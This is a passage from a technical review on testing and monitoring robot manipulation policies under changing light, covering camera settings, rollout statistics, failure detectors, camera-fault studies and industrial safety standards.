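A tester who wants to measure the policy alone should lock the cameras' exposure, gain and white balance at the values used for the demonstrations. Yang and colleagues kept both cameras at an exposure of 2.6 milliseconds, a gain of 0 and a white balance of 4,600 K from the first demonstration to the last test. They also worked only at night to avoid interference from daylight.

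If the demonstrations were recorded with a camera on automatic settings, the tester can let the settings stabilise under the training light, lock them, and repeat the baseline. Without this repeat, any effect of locking the settings would look like an effect of the changed light.

If a test is meant to show whether the complete robot will work in a given room, the camera should run in the mode it will use there. Success then shows that the camera and policy together can handle the change in light, but not that the policy could handle it with another camera.

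Testing the robot under both the old and new light, with the camera settings locked and automatic in each, shows how much the new light lowers the success rate and how much of that loss the camera's adjustments prevent. If the success rate falls by 50 percentage points with the settings locked and by 10 with them automatic, the adjustments prevent a loss of 40 points. Neither Cowling nor Yang and colleagues tested all four combinations.

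### Choosing the lighting conditions

The most informative plan changes one property of the light at a time, then several together. For a robot trained at 500 lux under neutral overhead lamps, it might look like this:

| Condition | Strength | Colour | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 lux | 4,000 K | Overhead |
| Dim | 125 lux | 4,000 K | Overhead |
| Bright | 2,000 lux | 4,000 K | Overhead |
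| Warm | 500 lux | 2,700 K | Overhead |
| Cool | 500 lux | 6,500 K | Overhead |
| Side | 500 lux | 4,000 K | One side |
| Combined | 125 lux | 2,700 K | One side |
| Moving shadow | 500 lux | 4,000 K | Overhead, partly blocked |
| Change during the task | 500 to 125 lux | 4,000 K | Overhead |

The tester should measure the lux at the table after every change, because moving a lamp to the side usually also changes how much light reaches the table. Some LED lamps also flicker or change tint when dimmed. The tester can check for a change of tint by photographing a grey card.

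Every lighting condition should use the same task. In the dataset Jin and colleagues recorded, each kind of lighting change has its own task, so comparing recordings of different changes mixes the effect of the light with that of the task.

To create the moving shadow, the tester can use a motor or a second arm to pass a card in front of the light at the same point in every rollout, for example when the gripper is 100 mm above the table. A person walking past is more realistic but harder to repeat. Testing the robot's own shadow needs no extra equipment. With the side lamp on, the tester can place the object in some positions where the arm shades it and others where it does not.

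A policy that succeeds under steady bright light and steady dim light might still fail when the light changes during the task. If the lamps dim halfway through the reach, a camera with automatic exposure needs time to adjust, and the policy receives unusually dark images just before the grasp. Switching the lamps at the same point in the movement in every rollout makes the results comparable.

Testing changes in combination is necessary because results from testing them separately do not reliably predict their combined effect. Xie and colleagues found that most pairs of changes in their simulator were about as hard as the harder change alone, whereas Fei and colleagues found that pairs in LIBERO-Plus reduced performance more than they would have if their effects were independent.

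Real rooms may be harder for a robot than staged tests. Pumacay and colleagues had a real arm slide a block to a target under three staged combinations of changes, then in three natural scenes with similar changes, such as a workbench and a dining table. The success rate was 12 to 18 percentage points lower in the natural scenes, with 50 attempts in each. A final test in the room where the robot will work is therefore worthwhile.

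The number of lighting settings tested matters as well as the number of rollouts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes a similar point that a claim about new objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried. *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, runs 20 episodes per task under changed light but draws its lighting settings from five random seeds, each used four times. The 20 episodes therefore give good evidence about a few lighting settings but much less about lighting in general.

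### What to record with each rollout

A lux reading measures the light in the room, so the tester also needs to measure the images. Useful measurements are average brightness, the share of pixels at the top and bottom of the range, colour saturation, and the ratios of red to green and blue to green. The tester should take these from the images the policy receives, before any video compression, and compare them with the same measurements from the training data.

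Image brightness is best measured in the first frame, before the arm's movement and the length of the attempt can affect it. Cowling found that low-light episodes with brighter front-camera images succeeded more often (a correlation of 0.40), but brightness was averaged over whole episodes, so it also depended on where the arm was and how long the attempt took. If the light changes during the task, the tester also needs measurements before and after the change.

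Jin and colleagues also store the object positions, lighting parameters, camera calibration and sensor timestamps. These records let others check later whether failures cluster at one end of the table or begin when a shadow arrives.

It also helps to record more than success or failure. The distance between the gripper and the object when the gripper closes can reveal a shift in aim before the robot starts to miss. Another option is to record the time to success. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) compared four policies on a real arm using the whole distribution of completion times. With 25 and 30 rollouts per object, this method usually detected the difference in two closely matched pairs of policies, while success rates at fixed time limits did not. Although the study compared policies rather than lights, the same method could show that a robot still succeeds under new light but takes twice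 as long.

### How many rollouts a test needs

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 80% of attempts under its training light and 60% under a new one. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this fall (the test's power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of rollouts per condition is

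$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

With 0.8, 0.6 and an average of 0.7, the numerator is about 3.25 and the denominator is 0.04, so the test needs 82 rollouts in each light. Smaller falls need many more:

| Success under new light (80% before) | Rollouts per condition |
|---|---|
| 70% | 294 |
| 60% | 82 |
| 50% | 39 |
| 40% | 23 |
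| 20% | 10 |

Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 papers on robot policies and found that 10 to 20 rollouts per condition was typical. With 20 rollouts, the chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 60% is only about 28%, and with 10 it is about 16%. Exact tests, which are safer for small samples, detect it even less often. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* quotes a Toyota Research Institute team's warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

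The full plan above, with nine conditions and 82 rollouts per condition, would take just over ten hours at 50 seconds per rollout, including the reset. It also includes eight comparisons with the baseline, which raises the chance of at least one false alarm to as much as a third. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by eight, which raises the requirement to 133 rollouts per condition. If that is too many, testing three or four important conditions properly is better than testing all nine with ten rollouts each.

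Simulation can provide some of the missing data. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real rollouts with many simulated ones to estimate real performance. For lighting tests, the simulator would need to imitate any automatic adjustments the real camera makes. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) instead uses a statistical test that accepts measures other than success or failure, to get more information from each real rollout.

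### Intervals, pairing and blind scoring

An interval gives the range of true success rates compatible with the data. According to Arkhangelskiy, 7 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true rate from 40% to 89%, and 14 in 20 with roughly 48% to 86%.

Confidence intervals matter most when a test finds no statistically significant difference, because the test may only have been too small to detect one. To claim that a policy tolerates a new light, the tester should show that the interval excludes any loss large enough to matter. If the true success rate is 80% in both lights, ruling out a loss of 10 percentage points with 80% power takes about 198 rollouts per condition, even with a one-sided test, which is more than detecting a large fall requires.

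Pairing means starting from the same object positions under every light. It removes the risk that one condition happens to get the easier positions. It can also reduce the number of rollouts, by an amount that depends on *d*, the share of positions where the two lights give different outcomes. If Δ is the difference in success, the number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-\Delta^2}\right)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

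If the success rate falls from 80% to 60% and position has no influence on the outcome, *d*, the proportion of pairs whose outcomes differ, is 0.44. The test then needs 84 pairs, so pairing saves no trials. If some positions are consistently easier than others and *d* falls to 0.30, 57 pairs are enough. In Cowling's experiment, the outcomes in normal and low light differed in 11 of 40 pairs, compared with about 16 expected by chance, so pairing would probably help on a similar bench.

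Object positions must match closely between attempts under different lights. Before each attempt in the CARROT experiment, the researchers laid a reference picture over the live camera view and moved the objects until the two lined up. In simulation, the tester can reuse the same random seeds.

The order of the rollouts matters because other things change during a session. Daylight grows stronger, motors warm up and someone may bump a camera. Arkhangelskiy found that one policy's completion rate fell from 57.8% with the external camera and the target bin on the same side of the table to 35.6% with them on opposite sides. Running short blocks under each light, in random order, spreads the effects of such changes over all the lighting conditions.

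Blind scoring keeps the scorer's expectations from affecting the results. It is fairly easy to hide which policy is running. In Arkhangelskiy's study, software selected the policy at random without showing the operator which one it was. The light is harder to hide because anyone in the room can see it. One solution is to return to the baseline light after each rollout, photograph the final scene and give the photographs to a scorer who does not know which light the robot worked under. A written definition of success, such as "the cherry rests in the bowl", reduces how much the scorer has to rely on judgement.

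### A checklist for claims of robustness

These questions help to judge a claim that a robot tolerates changes in lighting:

- Did the testers lock the camera or leave it on automatic, and did they use the same mode for the demonstrations?
- How much did the images change? A lux figure alone does not answer this.
- Which properties of the light changed, and how many different lights did the robot face?
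- Did the training data include these lights or close imitations of them?
- Does the task need precise aim or a choice between colours? Putting a banana in a bowl needs neither.
- Was success in normal light high enough to leave room for a fall?
- Does the interval for the difference exclude a loss that would matter in use?
- Did the testers repeat the same positions, mix the order and score without knowing the condition?

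## Detecting bad light during operation

Tests before deployment cover only the lighting the testers tried. A lamp can later fail or someone can open a blind, so the robot also needs checks that run while it works.

An empty mask from a colour rule is easy to catch, but a misplaced box from a detector or a misdirected reach from a policy is harder to catch because it looks like normal output. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), changed lighting and background shifted a VLA's approach sideways and in depth, so the gripper never reached the grasp position and the task stalled. Jin and colleagues' arm continued to the stack with an empty gripper.

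The simplest way to detect an empty gripper is to check whether the fingers have closed completely, which doesn't require a camera. This detects a missed grasp only after the attempt, and it doesn't detect when the gripper has picked up the wrong block.

### Checking the image

The next cheapest check compares each image's brightness, clipping and colour with the training images. If a statistic such as average brightness has mean μ and standard deviation σ in training, and its present value is *m*, the software can raise an alarm when

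$$\frac{|m-\mu|}{\sigma} > 3$$

For a normally distributed statistic, 0.27% of good images exceed this limit by chance. Checking 30 independent images per second therefore produces a false alarm about every 12 seconds, on average. Checking one image before each attempt produces a false alarm about once every 370 attempts.

Automatic exposure can hide a change in lighting from this check, as it largely did in Cowling's dim room. If the camera reports its exposure time and gain, the software should monitor those too.

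Average brightness is also a poor way to detect shadows. A shadow that darkens 2% of the image from 150 to 90 lowers the average by only 1.2 levels, although it may lie beside the object. The dim room lowered the average of Cowling's wrist camera by 31 levels, so a limit strict enough to detect the shadow would have stopped nearly all of the low-light attempts, including the 19 that succeeded.

Dividing the image into an 8 × 8 grid helps, because the same shadow can change the average of one cell by up to 60 levels. The gripper and the objects also change the cells, so the comparison works best on bare table with the arm parked and its shadow absent. Clipping also needs a local check, because a highlight of 20 × 20 pixels can hide a printed letter but covers only 0.13% of a 640 × 480 image.

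A grey reference patch lets the software predict whether a colour rule will still work. The software divides the patch's current linear values by those recorded at set-up, then applies the three resulting gains to the object's stored colour. For the yellow surface in the daylight example, the gains are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.4, and the predicted OpenCV hue is 40. The yellow range ends at 35, so the robot can stop before it looks for the block. The patch cannot be used to detect a shadow elsewhere on the table, and dirt, fading or the arm's shadow on the patch cause false alarms.

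### Comparing cameras, depth and movement

A robot with two cameras can compare the object positions estimated from each. If both estimates have a standard deviation of 2 mm and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.8 mm. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or 8.5 mm, would catch the 12 mm error from the first section if it affected only one estimate. It would miss the 5 mm error that brought a finger down on the object's edge. Both estimates can also be wrong in the same way, because a shadow on the table lies in the same place for both cameras.

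Depth is a better check for shadows. In the earlier example of a shadow merged with an object, a third of the mask would lie at table height, and a depth camera could detect this if the object is tall enough. Shiny or transparent objects and strong sunlight would cause both misses and false alarms.

A VLA does not output an object position, so the builder can run a separate detector alongside it and compare the detected position with the place where the gripper is about to close. This adds computation and another calibration, and the detector can fail under the same light.

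*ActFovea* (2026) checks whether the motion in the images matches the motion of the robot. In simulation with the VLA π0, it triggered a safe stop in every trial in which the camera kept repeating an old image. It also suppresses parts of the image that are irrelevant to the movement, and the success rate with patches pasted over the view rose from 49.3% to 90.3%. The motion check is useful against camera faults, but it would probably miss a steady tint or a fixed shadow, because these move through the image just as the table does.

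### Confidence and its calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the rate of success. Among attempts with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should succeed:

$$P(\text{success}\mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$$

A detector's confidence score can match its accuracy under one lamp but not under another. If boxes with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time in normal light but only 70% of the time in dim light, a fixed threshold of 0.8 accepts far more errors in dim light. The builder needs labelled images from both lighting conditions to discover this.

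In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) measured a VLA's confidence by averaging the probabilities it gave to its chosen movements. They tested four VLAs in simulation, with 500 attempts per group of tasks. In the six cases where they first tracked OpenVLA's confidence over time, calibration improved until about halfway through the task, then levelled off or got worse. A model can give a high probability to its next movement even after an error, such as knocking over the bottle it was supposed to pick up.

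Zollo and Zemel suggest stopping only when confidence is unusually low for that stage of the task and the hand is close to an object. This rule would have halted the arm before it knocked over a wine bottle in one example, but would have interrupted a successful grasp in another. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced calibration error by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. But all 20 use the same image, so the average may stay high if bad light shifts every predicted movement in the same direction.

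### Learned failure detectors

In *SAFE* (unrelated to the colour-correction network of the same name), Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to detect failures from a VLA policy's internal features, using successful and failed rollouts. The network outputs a failure score at each moment and adds less than a millisecond of computing time. The failures it flagged included missed grasps after which the arm carried on to the placing movement.

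The alarm threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the scores of successful calibration rollouts. If μₜ is their average at time *t* and *h*ₜ is a margin, the alarm sounds when

$$s_t > \mu_t + h_t$$

The operator chooses a maximum false-alarm rate, say 10% of successful attempts, and the method sets the margin to stay within it. This guarantee holds only if the new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. A new lamp can break that condition, so the alarm may sound constantly or not at all.

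Gu and colleagues measured how well the scores separate failures from successes, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A value of 78 means a random failed rollout scores higher than a random successful one 78% of the time. On tasks the detector had not trained on, the better version of SAFE averaged 78 in simulation. On a real arm, no method exceeded 64. For OpenVLA and π0-FAST, the same version of SAFE averaged 77, compared with 62 for the best measure based on the model's own confidence.

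Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE under changed conditions, which on the real robot included new objects, clutter and lighting. They then added rollouts with distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Each figure for the two detectors is an average over nine alarm settings:

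| Policy | Alarm on every attempt | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four cases, but on the real robot with π0, both did worse than an alarm that always sounds. Although such an alarm scores well here because about 58% of the attempts failed, the comparison still shows that both detectors were weak on this robot.

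Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried extra simulated rollouts under warm dim, cool bright and nearly dark lighting. A detector trained on all three did at least as well as one trained on a single light, but in most comparisons it did worse than one trained on the original mixture of distracting objects and rewordings. The detector therefore needs more than examples of bad light, even though its calibration rollouts must resemble the room.

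Other detectors flag plans that change from moment to moment. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes STAC, which compares successive predictions of the same movements. In Gu and colleagues' simulated tests on new tasks, STAC scored 85 with π0-FAST but only 48 with π0. Sampling ten predictions instead of one also made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower. STAC may miss a steady lighting error entirely, since the policy can keep aiming at the same wrong place.

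*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a plan-consistency check with a test for unusual internal features. How unusual an image looks does not determine whether a policy will fail, because the policy can succeed in a strange-looking scene and fail in a familiar one. A vision-language model can also monitor the video and judge the task's progress. This takes more computing, and if the model receives only the policy's images, it cannot recover a letter lost to clipping.

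False alarms take up a lot of operators' time when the robot usually succeeds. Suppose it succeeds in 950 of 1,000 attempts, and a detector catches 80% of the failures but also stops 10% of the successes. The detector raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each, the false alarms take more than three hours.

### What a VLA does when it loses a camera

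Suh, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Blackout vs. Freeze*, measured what happens when nothing stops a robot after it loses one camera's live images. They replaced the images with black frames or kept repeating the last one. A power cut could blacken a view, but a frozen image comes from a fault in the sensor or connection. Both are more extreme than ordinary lighting changes, which usually leave some current information in the image.

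They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T in simulation. The table shows π0.5 when it also received the position and orientation of its gripper and the positions of its two fingers, and the fault began at the start of the attempt. Each row covers 150 attempts. The force column counts attempts with a contact force above 100 newtons for at least five steps in a row:

| Camera fault | Task success | Moved another object over 2 cm | Sustained high force | Exceeded a joint speed limit |
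|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| External view black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| External view frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist view black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrist view frozen | 0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

A frozen wrist camera image was much more dangerous than a black one, because the robot touched something other than its target in 19.5% of time steps, compared with 1.4% with the black image. The arm moved almost normally at first, but its movements drifted from the correct ones as the frozen image became outdated.

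When the wrist view went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of attempts. A version trained without the gripper and finger positions dropped it in 28.7%.

On a real arm, π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten normal attempts and in nine of ten when the external camera's image was black. In two of those nine successes, the robot also touched something it should not have. It succeeded in five of ten attempts when the external image was frozen, and in none with a wrist-camera fault. Ten attempts per condition give only rough rates. The joint-limit problems seen in simulation did not appear consistently on the real arm.

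### Stopping, looking again and asking for help

The robot should stop before contact if the image is too poor to locate the object. If the robot is already holding something, it should normally keep its grip. The monitor must be able to interrupt a planned sequence of movements, which can last a second in some policies.

Slowing down is a suitable response to a mild warning. If the monitor takes half a second to detect a problem, a hand moving at 250 mm per second travels 125 mm in that time, while one moving at 50 mm per second travels 25 mm. Slowing down does not correct a steady error in aim.

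If the image is too dark, the robot can switch on a lamp, preferably one that was on in some of the demonstrations. It should wait for exposure and white balance to settle before it checks the image again. If glare or a shadow is the problem, it can back away along the path it just took and look from another pose, which also moves the arm's shadow.

After one or two failed retries, the robot should ask a person for help and show the image that caused the alarm. Continuing with only the remaining camera can be worse than waiting. Suh and colleagues replaced the features of a black external view with average features from training. The success rate rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of attempts in which the robot moved another object also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%.

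### Keeping people's protection separate

These checks should not be the safeguard that keeps a person's hand out of the gripper, because even a monitor that catches 80% of task failures misses one in five. ANSI explains that a robot cell can have separate safety devices that detect a person entering and stop the robot. These devices still work if the task camera mistakes a shadow for a block.

ISO 10218, the current international standard for industrial robots, has two parts, and the second covers complete robot applications and cells (ISO, 2025). That part addresses fault detection, guarding, separation distances and protective stops, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics*. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists performance level d or an equivalent as the default reliability for both a protective stop and the reduced-speed function, which limits the robot to 250 mm per second. That level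 allows, on average, less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2022), part 4-2 of the IEC 61496 series, gives specific light levels for devices that use one camera and their own lighting to watch a fixed pattern, such as a checkerboard. A person who blocks part of the pattern triggers a stop. Darkness can also hide the pattern, so the same mechanism can trigger a stop when the camera loses its view.

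Such a device must work normally with 100 to 1,500 lux on the pattern, unless the supplier specifies lower limits. Outside that range it may stop the machine unnecessarily, but it must not "fail to danger", which means failing in a way that leaves people unprotected. Cowling's dim room, at 45 lux, would be below the standard range. Shadows, changing light and automatic adjustments of gain or shutter time must not reduce detection below the specified level.

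The tests use black, white and retroreflective objects, and one test leaves an object in the position with the least contrast for 96 hours. If the device uses a reference object to monitor ageing, changes in that object must not make the device unsafe. A builder's grey card has no such guarantee. These rules do not cover stereo cameras, which have their own part of the series, or the camera that a VLA uses for its task.

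Accident statistics may not show the role of light. Suh and colleagues cite an analysis of 303 human–robot incidents, more than 60% of which were attributed to unexpected activation. That category is based on what the robot did, so it does not show how many incidents, if any, began with a bad image. To trace an incident to lighting, investigators would need the images from just before it, the camera's exposure and white-balance settings, and a record of which lamps were on. They would have this data if the robot saved the last minute of it whenever it stopped.
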